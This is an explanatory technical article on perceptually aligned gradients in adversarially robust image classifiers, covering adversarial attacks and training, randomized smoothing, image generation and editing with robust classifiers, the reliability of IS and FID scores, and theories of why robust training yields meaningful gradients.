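# Perceptually aligned gradients in adversarially robust image classifiers, and their use in generating images

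## Classifiers, adversarial attacks and the first sight of meaningful gradients

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "crab". For any picture, one can calculate how to change each pixel so that the classifier favours a given label more strongly. In most classifiers, the calculated changes look like random noise. Some classifiers instead produce changes that a person would also recognise as making the picture more like the label. Researchers say these classifiers have perceptually aligned gradients (PAG).

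Perceptually aligned gradients appear in robust classifiers, which keep much of their accuracy when an adversary makes small, deliberately harmful changes to the image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported them as an unintended benefit of robustness in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a paper mostly about how robustness can reduce accuracy. These gradients make it possible to generate recognisable pictures with a network trained only to classify images, by repeatedly calculating the gradient and changing the image slightly each time.

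### From pixels to probabilities

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so 784 numbers. The tiny colour photographs in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, have 3,072 numbers each. Photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, typically enter a network at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. In formulas, x stands for this list.

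The network passes x through layers of arithmetic and ends with one number per class. These are the class scores, or logits. A logit can take any value, and the class with the highest one wins. A function called softmax turns the scores S into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp S_k(x)}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. During training, a loss function compares these probabilities with the correct label y. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, which is close to zero when the correct class's probability p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y falls towards 0. Training adjusts the network's internal constants, its weights θ, to make the average loss small.

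Changing an image to raise its "dog" score can give a different result from changing it to raise the probability of "dog". The probability can go up because the dog score rises, or only because every other score falls.

### Input gradients

Training relies on backpropagation to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. Backpropagation can also compute the derivative with respect to each pixel value while the weights stay fixed. The result is the input gradient, which contains one number for each pixel value in the image. Each number is the rate at which the loss, or a chosen class score, changes as that pixel value increases.

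*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains the input gradient by starting with a linear classifier, whose score is S_c(x) = w·x + b. The gradient of this score is the weight vector w, which is the same for every image. A deep network is far from linear, but near any particular image it is approximately linear, with the gradient at that image as its weights. The gradient therefore describes the effect of very small changes to that image, but not necessarily of large ones.

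We can use this gradient in two ways. We can ignore the signs and display the magnitudes as a saliency map, which is brightest where a small change would affect the score most. Or we can keep the signs and add a small multiple of the gradient to the image, which raises the class score. Simonyan and colleagues did both. Using the second method, they started from a blank image, repeatedly raised the score of a chosen class, and got pictures with recognisable traces of that class from an ordinary network. But they had to subtract a penalty on the overall size of the pixel values from the score. They also found that maximising the probability instead of the score gave visually poor results, which fits the point above about other classes' scores.

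The raw input gradients of ordinary networks look noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) thought it more likely that the derivative fluctuates sharply over very short distances than that the scattered pixels really matter to the network's decision. To illustrate, they moved an image along a line so short that a person could not tell the images at its two ends apart. The network classified every point on the line correctly, but the partial derivatives at a single pixel still varied widely.

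### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers mostly measure the size of a change to an image with one of two norms of δ, the list of differences between the changed image and the original. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so limiting it lets every pixel change a little but none change a lot. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the images, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Limiting it caps that sum, which the adversary can concentrate in a few pixels or spread across many.

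*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a change with an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 grey levels (the whole range from black to white), 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Shifting every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by one grey level gives an ℓ∞ distance of only 0.004 but an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5. Figures in the two norms, or for images of different sizes, are therefore not directly comparable.

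Both norms are crude measures of how different two images look to people. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel produces a large distance in either norm, but hardly anyone would notice the change.

### Adversarial examples

Robust classifiers are meant to fix a problem that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought to light in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image, measured in ℓ2, that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. They always found one, nearly always too faint to see, and named the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of demonstrations, the network AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

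The failure depends on the direction of the change to the image, not just its size. In their MNIST comparison, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left the digits perfectly legible but reduced accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that requires only a linear classifier. If an image has n values and the weights have average magnitude m, moving each value by a small ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε·m·n, which is large when n is in the tens of thousands. The same reasoning gives a one-step attack on deep networks called the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only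 its signs, and adds ε times those signs to the image. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, was enough for the attack to succeed on an ImageNet network. The best-known result is a panda that the network relabels "gibbon", which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces.

An untargeted attack only raises the loss for the correct label, so any misclassification counts as success. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label t.

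One step is a blunt tool, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In its ℓ∞ form each step is

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(i)}, y)\right)$$

where L is the loss, ∇_x L its input gradient and α the step size. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which moves the image back inside the permitted distance ε from the original whenever a step has carried it outside. For ℓ∞ this means clipping each value to within ε of where it started. For ℓ2 it means shrinking the whole change until its length is ε.

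Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for PGD as the standard attack. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at many different perturbed images but at very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Their argument is empirical, and they acknowledged that it does not rule out rare, worse perturbations that gradient methods fail to find.

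### Training against the attack

If attacks are this easy to compute, a natural defence is to train on them. Goodfellow and colleagues did so with their one-step method and cut one MNIST network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon_{\text{train}}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

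The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change δ, no larger than the training budget ε_train, that raises the loss most. The 𝔼 averages the resulting loss over the training images, and the outer minimum is over the weights. In practice, each round of adversarial training takes a batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current network, and then updates the weights so that the perturbed images get their original labels. This is slow because every update needs new attacks.

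Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unmodified images. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, a standard classifier, trained only for accuracy on unmodified images, got 92.2% of CIFAR-10 test images right, but only 8.8% under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.314. A network adversarially trained against attacks of that size scored 88.4% on unmodified images and 68.7% under attack. Robustness is therefore a matter of degree, and always relative to a norm and an attack size. Robust networks also assign lower probabilities to their top class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives 60–70% as typical for correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95% or more for many standard networks.

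A different route to robustness, randomized smoothing, leaves the attack out of it. Take any network f and replace its output by the average over many copies of the image with Gaussian noise η of standard deviation σ added:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\eta)\right]$$

Cohen and colleagues use a close variant that returns whichever label f gives most often to the noisy copies. They proved that this label cannot change within a certain ℓ2 radius of x, which grows with σ and with the top class's lead over the runner-up. Adversarial training offers no such proof for large networks. However, nobody can compute the average exactly, so users estimate it from random samples.

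### The observation of 2018

Tsipras and colleagues wanted to show that robustness can conflict with ordinary accuracy, and they built a small mathematical model in which it provably does. Towards the end of the paper, they examined what robust networks had learned by looking at their input gradients.

They trained standard and robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with related classes grouped into a few broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. For a sample of test images, they displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, only clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest to make it visible. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and the outlines of objects, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversarial training, while the standard networks' gradients had no pattern that a person could make out.

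They then attacked the networks with larger budgets than any ordinary attack would use. Starting from a test image, they ran PGD to find the image with the highest loss within a given distance. For the photographs, that distance was many times the training budget.

| Dataset | Norm | Training budget | Attack budget | Attack ÷ training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
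| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 0.125 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, an ℓ2 distance of 1 is less than one grey level per value. A distance of 40 is about 26 grey levels per value, which anyone can see. (The exception in the table is MNIST under ℓ∞, where the training budget of 0.3 was already large enough for visible changes.)

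With perturbations that large, attacks on standard networks produced noisy versions of the original image, while attacks on robust networks added features of another class, and the results could often pass for examples of that class. The attack was untargeted, so PGD was only increasing the loss on the correct label, not aiming for a particular wrong one. On a robust network, adding features of another class was apparently the most effective way to do that.

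At this point the word "attack" becomes less accurate. If an image of one animal now looks like another, a classifier that labels it as the second animal has hardly made a mistake. Tsipras and colleagues note that training against budgets of this size would be impossible, because such changes can truly alter the class.

Some earlier defences had appeared to work only because they made the gradients useless to an attacker, and better attacks defeated them. The result is evidence against this explanation for adversarial training, because a gradient that leads to a recognisable image of another class is still useful to an attacker.

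Finally, they blended each original with its attacked version in varying proportions and got a smooth, plausible-looking transition from one class to the other. Until then such transitions had mostly come from models built to generate images, like generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that a second cannot tell from real ones. GAN training is also a min-max problem. Tsipras and colleagues conjectured that this was not a coincidence, but gave no argument beyond the resemblance.

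All of these findings rest on visual inspection of the pictures, first by Tsipras and colleagues and then by their readers. The study had no numerical measure of alignment and no panel of independent viewers, and Tsipras and colleagues called the gradient experiments "only exploratory".

Earlier work had found parts of this effect. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that adversarial training made a network's weights more localised and easier to interpret. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained networks with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. When they attacked these networks to turn handwritten 0s and 1s into other digits, many of the results strongly resembled the intended digit. Accuracy was then a poor measure of robustness, because the "wrong" answer was arguably right, so they asked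 11 people to judge how reasonable the misclassifications were. Their images were greyscale digits and letters. The 2018 paper extended the effect to colour photographs and to the most widely used method of robust training.

### Three phenomena under one name

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) introduced the term "perceptually aligned gradients" in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* They used it for the finding that repeatedly changing an image using a robust classifier's gradients makes it resemble the target class, and they showed that this happens with randomized smoothing as well as adversarial training. Other researchers then used the term for related effects. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) distinguished three phenomena that it had been used to describe.

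In one sense, "perceptually aligned gradients" (PAG) refers to the gradient map, which is a classifier's input gradient displayed as a picture. A robust classifier's map highlights the parts of the image that matter for its class and leaves out distractions. Ganz and colleagues use PAG in this sense.

Another is generation, the sense of Kaur and colleagues, in which the gradient serves as a direction to follow over many steps.

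Third, Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to an image, compute the gradient of the class score, and average the gradients over about 50 noisy copies. The resulting maps look sharper and cleaner than the raw gradient, even though the network is ordinary. This result belongs with the other two because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average class score, so the method in effect estimates the input gradient of a smoothed classifier.

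Srinivas and colleagues group all three under PAG because all involve the gradients of robust models, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. A map can highlight exactly the right region and still be useless for generation, because a magnitude doesn't show whether a pixel should become lighter or darker. Generation also requires the gradient to point in a sensible direction at every intermediate image along the path, and most of those are not natural photographs.

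Newer methods use these gradients to generate images. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), for example, cites the observation of Tsipras and colleagues as a reason to steer images towards a class with the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier.

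## How an attack on a robust classifier generates an image

The large attacks that Tsipras and colleagues ran in 2018 were untargeted, meaning they did not choose which class the image would move towards. Choosing the class turns the attack into an image generator. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained one robust classifier per dataset, froze its weights, and used it to generate images from scratch and edit existing ones. They deliberately kept the method simple, with no second network, almost no tuning, and none of the penalties that earlier researchers needed to get images out of ordinary classifiers.

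As a first check, they ran targeted PGD on photographs from Restricted ImageNet, pushing each one towards several other classes with 500 steps of length 1 and a very large ℓ2 budget of 300. In the examples they show, the same photograph turns into something like a dog, a turtle or an insect, depending on the target.

### The loop

To generate an image of class y from nothing, the procedure searches around a random starting image, the seed x₀, for the image with the lowest loss for that class:

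$$x = \arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon_{\text{gen}}} L(x', y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{G}_y$$

L is the cross-entropy loss. The generation budget ε_gen is the largest ℓ2 distance the image may move from its seed. 𝒢_y is a simple distribution fitted to real images of class y, and its samples look like blurry patterns of colour. The rest of the procedure is deterministic, so all the variety among images of one class comes from the seed.

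PGD finds an approximate minimum. The group published its code as a software library called robustness, and the library's documentation, *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, spells out the ℓ2 version of the step. With the sign set for a targeted attack, it is

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(i)} - \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right), \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x^{(i)}, y)$$

where α is the step size and Π the projection. Suppose the target is the ImageNet class "anemone fish". One image then goes through the following steps:

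1. Draw a seed, a 224 × 224 blur with no fish in it. If the classifier gives "anemone fish" a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6.
2. Backpropagate the loss to the pixels to get the input gradient g.
3. Divide g by its own length, multiply by α and subtract the result from the image. With α = 1, the image moves a distance of exactly 1.
4. Measure the distance from the seed. If it is over the budget of 40, shrink the whole accumulated change until it fits. At a distance of 40.5, for instance, every value gives back about 1.2% of its change.
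5. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new image, and stop after 60 rounds.

The division in step 3 matters more than it might seem. In terms of the class scores S, the direction of each step is

$$-\nabla_x L = \nabla_x S_y - \sum_k p_k \nabla_x S_k$$

The step therefore raises the target's score, S_y, relative to an average of all the scores, weighted by the classifier's current probabilities. As the target's probability p_y approaches 1, that average approaches S_y, so the two terms cancel and the gradient shrinks towards zero. With raw gradients, the image would nearly stop changing once p_y was close to 1. Rescaling keeps every step the same length, so the image continues to change long after that.

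Santurkar and colleagues describe this process as maximising the class score, but the formula actually raises the class probability. Simonyan and colleagues had found that raising the probability gives poor pictures with an ordinary network.

### Settings

Every classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and went through adversarial training with seven-step ℓ2 attacks. The generation settings were as follows:

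| Dataset | Training budget | Generation budget | Steps | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 3.5 | 40 | 60 | 1 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 40 | 60 | 1 |

They started from 0.5, a common benchmark value for CIFAR-10, and set the other training budgets by scaling it up roughly with the square root of the number of pixel values. They lacked the computing power to search for better budgets.

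On ImageNet, 60 steps of length 1 could move the image a distance of 60, so the limit of 40 can take effect. On CIFAR-10, 60 steps of length 0.5 can move the image at most 30, which is exactly the distance limit, so the number of steps is the effective limit.

### The scores of 2019

Santurkar and colleagues showed randomly chosen samples, many of which are easy to recognise as the intended class. They compared their method with other generators using two automatic measures, both of which pass the images through Inception, an ordinary (non-robust) ImageNet classifier.

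The Inception Score (IS) uses Inception's output probabilities:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right)$$

Here p(y|x) is the set of class probabilities for one image, p(y) is their average over all the generated images, and D_KL measures how much the two differ. The score is high when Inception assigns most of the probability for each image to one class and the images cover the classes evenly. Barratt and Sharma (2018) prove in *A Note on the Inception Score* that the score ranges from 1 to 1,000 when there are 1,000 classes.

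The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) ignores the labels and uses 2,048 internal features that Inception computes for each image. It compares their means μ and covariances Σ in real (r) and generated (g) images:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower scores are better. The first term grows when the generated images differ from real ones on average, and the second grows when they vary in different ways or by different amounts than real ones do.

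Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained BigGAN, the main competing model, at a larger scale than any previous GAN, as described in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. WGAN-GP is an older and weaker GAN.

| Measure | Real training images | Robust classifier | BigGAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS, ImageNet | 331.9 | 259.0 | 233.1 | 11.6 |
| FID, ImageNet | – | 36.0 | 7.4 | – |
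| IS, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 9.22 | 8.4 |

On ImageNet, the classifier scored better than the best GAN at the time on one measure and much worse on the other. On CIFAR-10, it scored worse than both GANs.

### Why the two measures disagree

Santurkar and colleagues' explanation is that their samples are themselves adversarial examples. The loop changes an image to make one classifier more confident, and adversarial examples made for one network often work on others. Some of Inception's confidence may therefore come from the attack also working on Inception, and higher confidence raises IS. GANs are instead trained to produce images that pass as real, which is closer to what FID measures.

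Barratt and Sharma had already shown that an attack can badly distort IS. They ran nearly the same loop directly on Inception, taking 100 tiny signed-gradient steps towards each class in turn. They reached an IS of 986 starting from random noise and 900 starting from the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, although the GAN's images looked no more natural than before.

The robust classifier's samples are a milder case. The optimisation loop never had access to Inception, and people can also recognise the objects, so Inception's confidence is at least partly justified. Santurkar and colleagues did not measure how much of the Inception score of 259.0 came from the attack transferring to Inception.

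IS also favours this method. It rewards even coverage of the classes, which the method got automatically because the 50,000 scored samples were spread evenly over them. And as Brock and colleagues point out, IS does not penalise a lack of variety within a class, whereas FID does. A generator that produced one convincing picture for each class, repeated 50 times, could get a nearly perfect IS.

The CIFAR-10 result fits the same explanation but is weak evidence for it, because Inception's labels don't match the ten CIFAR-10 classes. When Barratt and Sharma ran Inception on real CIFAR-10 photographs, its ten most common labels included "moving van", "threshing machine" and "milk can". Inception has no single label for "cat", so pushing an image towards "cat" on a CIFAR-10 classifier need not push it towards any one Inception label. The mismatch also makes IS a poor measure of any generator's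 image quality on CIFAR-10.

The comparison with BigGAN has a separate problem, because its two ImageNet figures come from different models. The IS of 233.1 is for BigGAN at 256 × 256 pixels, where the FID was 9.3. The FID of 7.4 is for a deeper version at 128 × 128 pixels, where the IS was 166.5. (Santurkar and colleagues do note the difference in resolution for IS.)

BigGAN can also score higher than 233.1. Its users can trade variety for quality by keeping the random inputs close to zero, and Brock and colleagues had set this trade-off so that the IS matched that of real validation images. When they maximized IS instead, the same model reached 291 with an FID of about 25. Both figures are better than the robust classifier's 259.0 and 36.0, so the classifier outscored BigGAN only when BigGAN was not tuned for IS.

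Perturbations too faint to see can also distort FID. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) describes such perturbations raising the FID between ImageNet and its perturbed copy to about 7,900. In principle, part of the 36.0 could come from patterns that a person would not notice.

Still, 36.0 is far from current results. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) re-measured many ImageNet generators at 256 × 256 pixels with the same code. Leading systems that had not trained on FID scored between 1.0 and 1.2, and a generator trained to lower its FID scored 0.72. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reports 1.11 for a generator that needs only a few steps.

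Real validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 in Yang and colleagues' test, which is worse than the leading generators' scores. But in their preference study, people chose real photographs more often than the output of the strongest generator tested. FID is therefore not a reliable guide to realism below about 2. A gap between 36 and 1 still indicates a difference in realism, even allowing for differences in resolution and code.

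The classifier used to generate the ImageNet samples labelled only 45% of images correctly, compared with 76–78% for the ordinary Inception networks in Barratt and Sharma's tests. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would get 0.1%, so the robust network had still learned a great deal about them, evidently enough to generate recognisable examples of many.

### Editing images with the same loop

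The other applications in the 2019 paper use the same loop but change the starting image, the limit on how far the image can move from that start, or the quantity to optimise.

| Task | Images | Generation budget | Steps | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Two-class datasets | 60 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Translation | ImageNet | 60 | 80 | 1 |
| Super-resolution, 7× | CIFAR-10 | 15 | 50 | 1 |
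| Super-resolution, 8× | Restricted ImageNet | 8 | 40 | 1 |
| Inpainting | Restricted ImageNet | 21 | 720 | 0.1 |

(The paper's appendix seems to have the headings for steps and step size swapped for super-resolution and inpainting. Read literally, it calls for 0.1 steps of size 720. The table above puts them the other way round.)

**Translation** turns an image of one class into an image of another, such as a horse into a zebra. It starts from a real photograph of a horse instead of the random seed, with "zebra" as the target class, and is otherwise the same. Santurkar and colleagues trained separate classifiers, with a training budget of 5, to tell horses from zebras, apples from oranges, and summer from winter landscapes. The training data did not need matched pairs, such as the same landscape in both seasons.

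In the successful examples, the loop changes colours and textures, and adds or removes stripes. It can only change features the classifier has learned to use, and one horse–zebra classifier failed because it had apparently learned to associate horses with blue sky. The loop also works on a rough sketch of an animal, drawn by a graduate student with no training in art, and adds realistic detail while keeping the outline.

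**Super-resolution** tries to recover a detailed image from a small one. The starting point is the small image x_L, enlarged by simply repeating its pixels (written ↑), and a tight budget keeps the result close to it:

$$\hat{x}_H = \arg\min_{\|x'-\uparrow(x_L)\| < \varepsilon_{\text{gen}}} L(x', y)$$

Lowering the loss for the correct class sharpens the features that the classifier associates with that class. For Restricted ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues shrank photographs by a factor of eight so they could compare each reconstruction with the original.

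They measured the error with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error, so a higher PSNR means a smaller error. The robust classifier averaged 21.53, against 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging images by fitting smooth curves through neighbouring pixels. The difference is probably real, because the 95% confidence intervals (21.49–21.58 and 21.25–21.35) do not overlap. But it is tiny, with typical errors of about 21.4 grey levels for the classifier and 22.0 for bicubic interpolation.

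The classifier also had an advantage over bicubic interpolation, since only the loop uses the image's class. Its results look much sharper, especially around the object, although some blockiness from the enlarged pixels remains. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that starting from the bicubic version would reduce this.

**Inpainting** fills in a missing part of an image. They replaced a 60 × 60 patch, about 7% of the picture, with the image's average colour, and then solved

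$$x_I = \arg\min_{x'}\; L(x', y) + \lambda\,\|(x - x')\odot(1-m)\|_2$$

The mask m is 1 inside the damaged patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists value by value. The second term therefore penalises only changes outside the patch, with a strength set by the constant λ. The method needs the correct class y, which the classifier can usually predict from the damaged image.

Many of the filled-in patches look close to the original. Santurkar and colleagues sort the failures into "good" ones, where the patch differs from the original but suits the rest of the picture, and "bad" ones, where the patch is plainly wrong. They show pictures of the inpainting and translation results but give no error measurements.

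**Feature painting** drops the class altogether. Just before its final layer, a network summarises the image as a list of numbers, its representation R(x), and each class score is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. Engstrom and colleagues had found in 2019 that raising a single one of them in a robust network changes the image in a consistent, meaningful way, for example by adding stripes. To paint a feature f onto a chosen region m, the loop maximises that one number and penalises changes outside the region:

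$$x_I = \arg\max_{x'}\; R(x')_f - \lambda_P\,\|(x - x')\odot(1-m)\|$$

In their example, a user adds a duck to a photograph, then grass, then sky, each with a separate run of the loop.

The library's documentation also includes a variant that optimises an image to match an entire representation. It starts from a grey image with a little noise and, over 10,000 steps, minimises the distance between the image's representation and that of a chosen CIFAR-10 photograph. The budget of 1,000 far exceeds the distance between any two CIFAR-10 images, so in practice it does not limit how much the image can change.

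## Why robust training removes meaningless directions from the gradient

Every use of the loop depends on the classifier's gradient pointing in a sensible direction. But the adversarial training objective only measures whether the network keeps its labels when an attacker changes the pixels slightly, and doesn't specify how gradients should look.

An image can change in as many independent directions as it has pixel values, and most of those changes mean nothing to a person. The proposed explanations start from the observation that a standard classifier's output depends on these changes anyway, and that robust training weakens that dependence. They differ in how precisely they define the directions that disappear from the gradient, and in how much they prove.

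### Features that an attacker can flip

The small mathematical model that Tsipras and colleagues built in 2018 has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and "images" made of d + 1 numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The first number is a strong feature, which gives the right class 95% of the time when p = 0.95. Each of the others is a weak feature, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is shifted very slightly towards the right class. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore use the average.

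An attacker who may change every number by 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 barely affects the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1.

No classifier can avoid this tradeoff. When the attacker flips the weak features of an image whose x₁ is right, the result looks exactly like an unmodified image of the other class whose x₁ is wrong. A very accurate classifier has to classify the unmodified image by its weak features, so it gets the attacked one wrong. When p = 0.95, images with a correct x₁ are 19 times as common as images with a wrong one. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an error rate of δ on unmodified images can then be right at most 19δ of the time under attack, so an accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and an accuracy of 96% limits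 it to 76%. They also prove that, for one standard type of linear classifier, ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy on unmodified images but under 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% on both.

The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, so the model also applies to gradients. The averaging classifier's gradient is spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates, each almost uninformative on its own, while the gradient of a classifier that relies on x₁ alone has a single nonzero entry. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave none to pixels below a certain level of correlation.

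Tsipras and colleagues use invariance to argue that the features that survive robust training should be closer to the ones people use. A network with a low loss on every permitted perturbation must ignore those perturbations, and people ignore them too. The argument is plausible but loose, because small pixel changes are only a fraction of what people ignore. A network could ignore all of them and still rely on something a person would not, like the blue sky in the horse–zebra example.

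Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the distinction between strong and weak features into general definitions. A feature f is any function that maps an image to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

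$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

Here Δ is the set of permitted perturbations. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, they changed each training image very slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it some other label t, then labelled it t. To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

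| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, t random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, t fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network had learned to classify real photographs from patterns that people cannot see. In the version with random labels, a small amount of visible information might leak in, since a perturbation towards "cat" could make an image slightly more cat-like. Leakage can't explain the result in the other version, where every image of a class gets the same wrong label. If every dog is labelled "cat", for example, a network that used visible dog features would do worse on correctly labelled test photographs.

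They also ran the reverse experiment, building images that contained mainly what a robust network's representation captures. Ordinary training on those images produced a classifier with good accuracy even under attack.

"Meaningless" therefore has to be read as "meaningless to people". Some of what looks like noise in a standard gradient is real information about the class. (Not all of it need be. Ilyas and colleagues mention a construction by Preetum Nakkiran of adversarial examples that exploit no useful features at all.)

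Ilyas and colleagues prove the effect on gradients for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier then has the gradient Σ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ magnifies any direction in which the data vary little, even if the classes barely differ there. For example, if μ = (1, 0.1) and the variances are 1 and 0.01, the gradient is (1, 10), which is 79° away from the line joining the two means.

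Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget learns the same μ but replaces Σ with a blend of Σ and the identity matrix I:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where λ falls as the training budget grows. At λ = 10, the variances in the example become 1.19 and 0.14, the gradient becomes (0.84, 0.73), and the angle drops to 35°. Their theorem concerns the worst case over all possible μ, and it covers training budgets up to some limit. Within this model, robust training provably turns the gradient towards the other class. But a photograph collection is not two bell-shaped clouds, and a deep network is not a linear classifier.

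### Recognisable images far outside the training budget

All of this concerns perturbations within the training budget. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that robust training also changes a network's behaviour much further away. They looked for a change δ that would give one photograph, x₁, the representation R (the numbers just before the final layer) of another, x₂:

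$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta} \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

With a standard network, it is easy to alter an image x₁ until its representation nearly matches that of another image x₂. The result often still looks like x₁, so two images can have nearly identical representations and nothing visible in common. With a robust network, the same search produces an image with the main features of x₂, whichever image it starts from, so the representation is approximately invertible in this sense.

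The training budget was 3, while two 224 × 224 photographs whose values typically differ by 0.3 lie about 116 apart, nearly 40 times as far. Engstrom and colleagues tested how closely they could match the representation of x₂ when they limited how far x₁ could move. With a standard network, a short move was enough for a close match. With a robust network, a close match required a limit far above the training budget, though traces of x₂ appeared in the image even under a tight limit.

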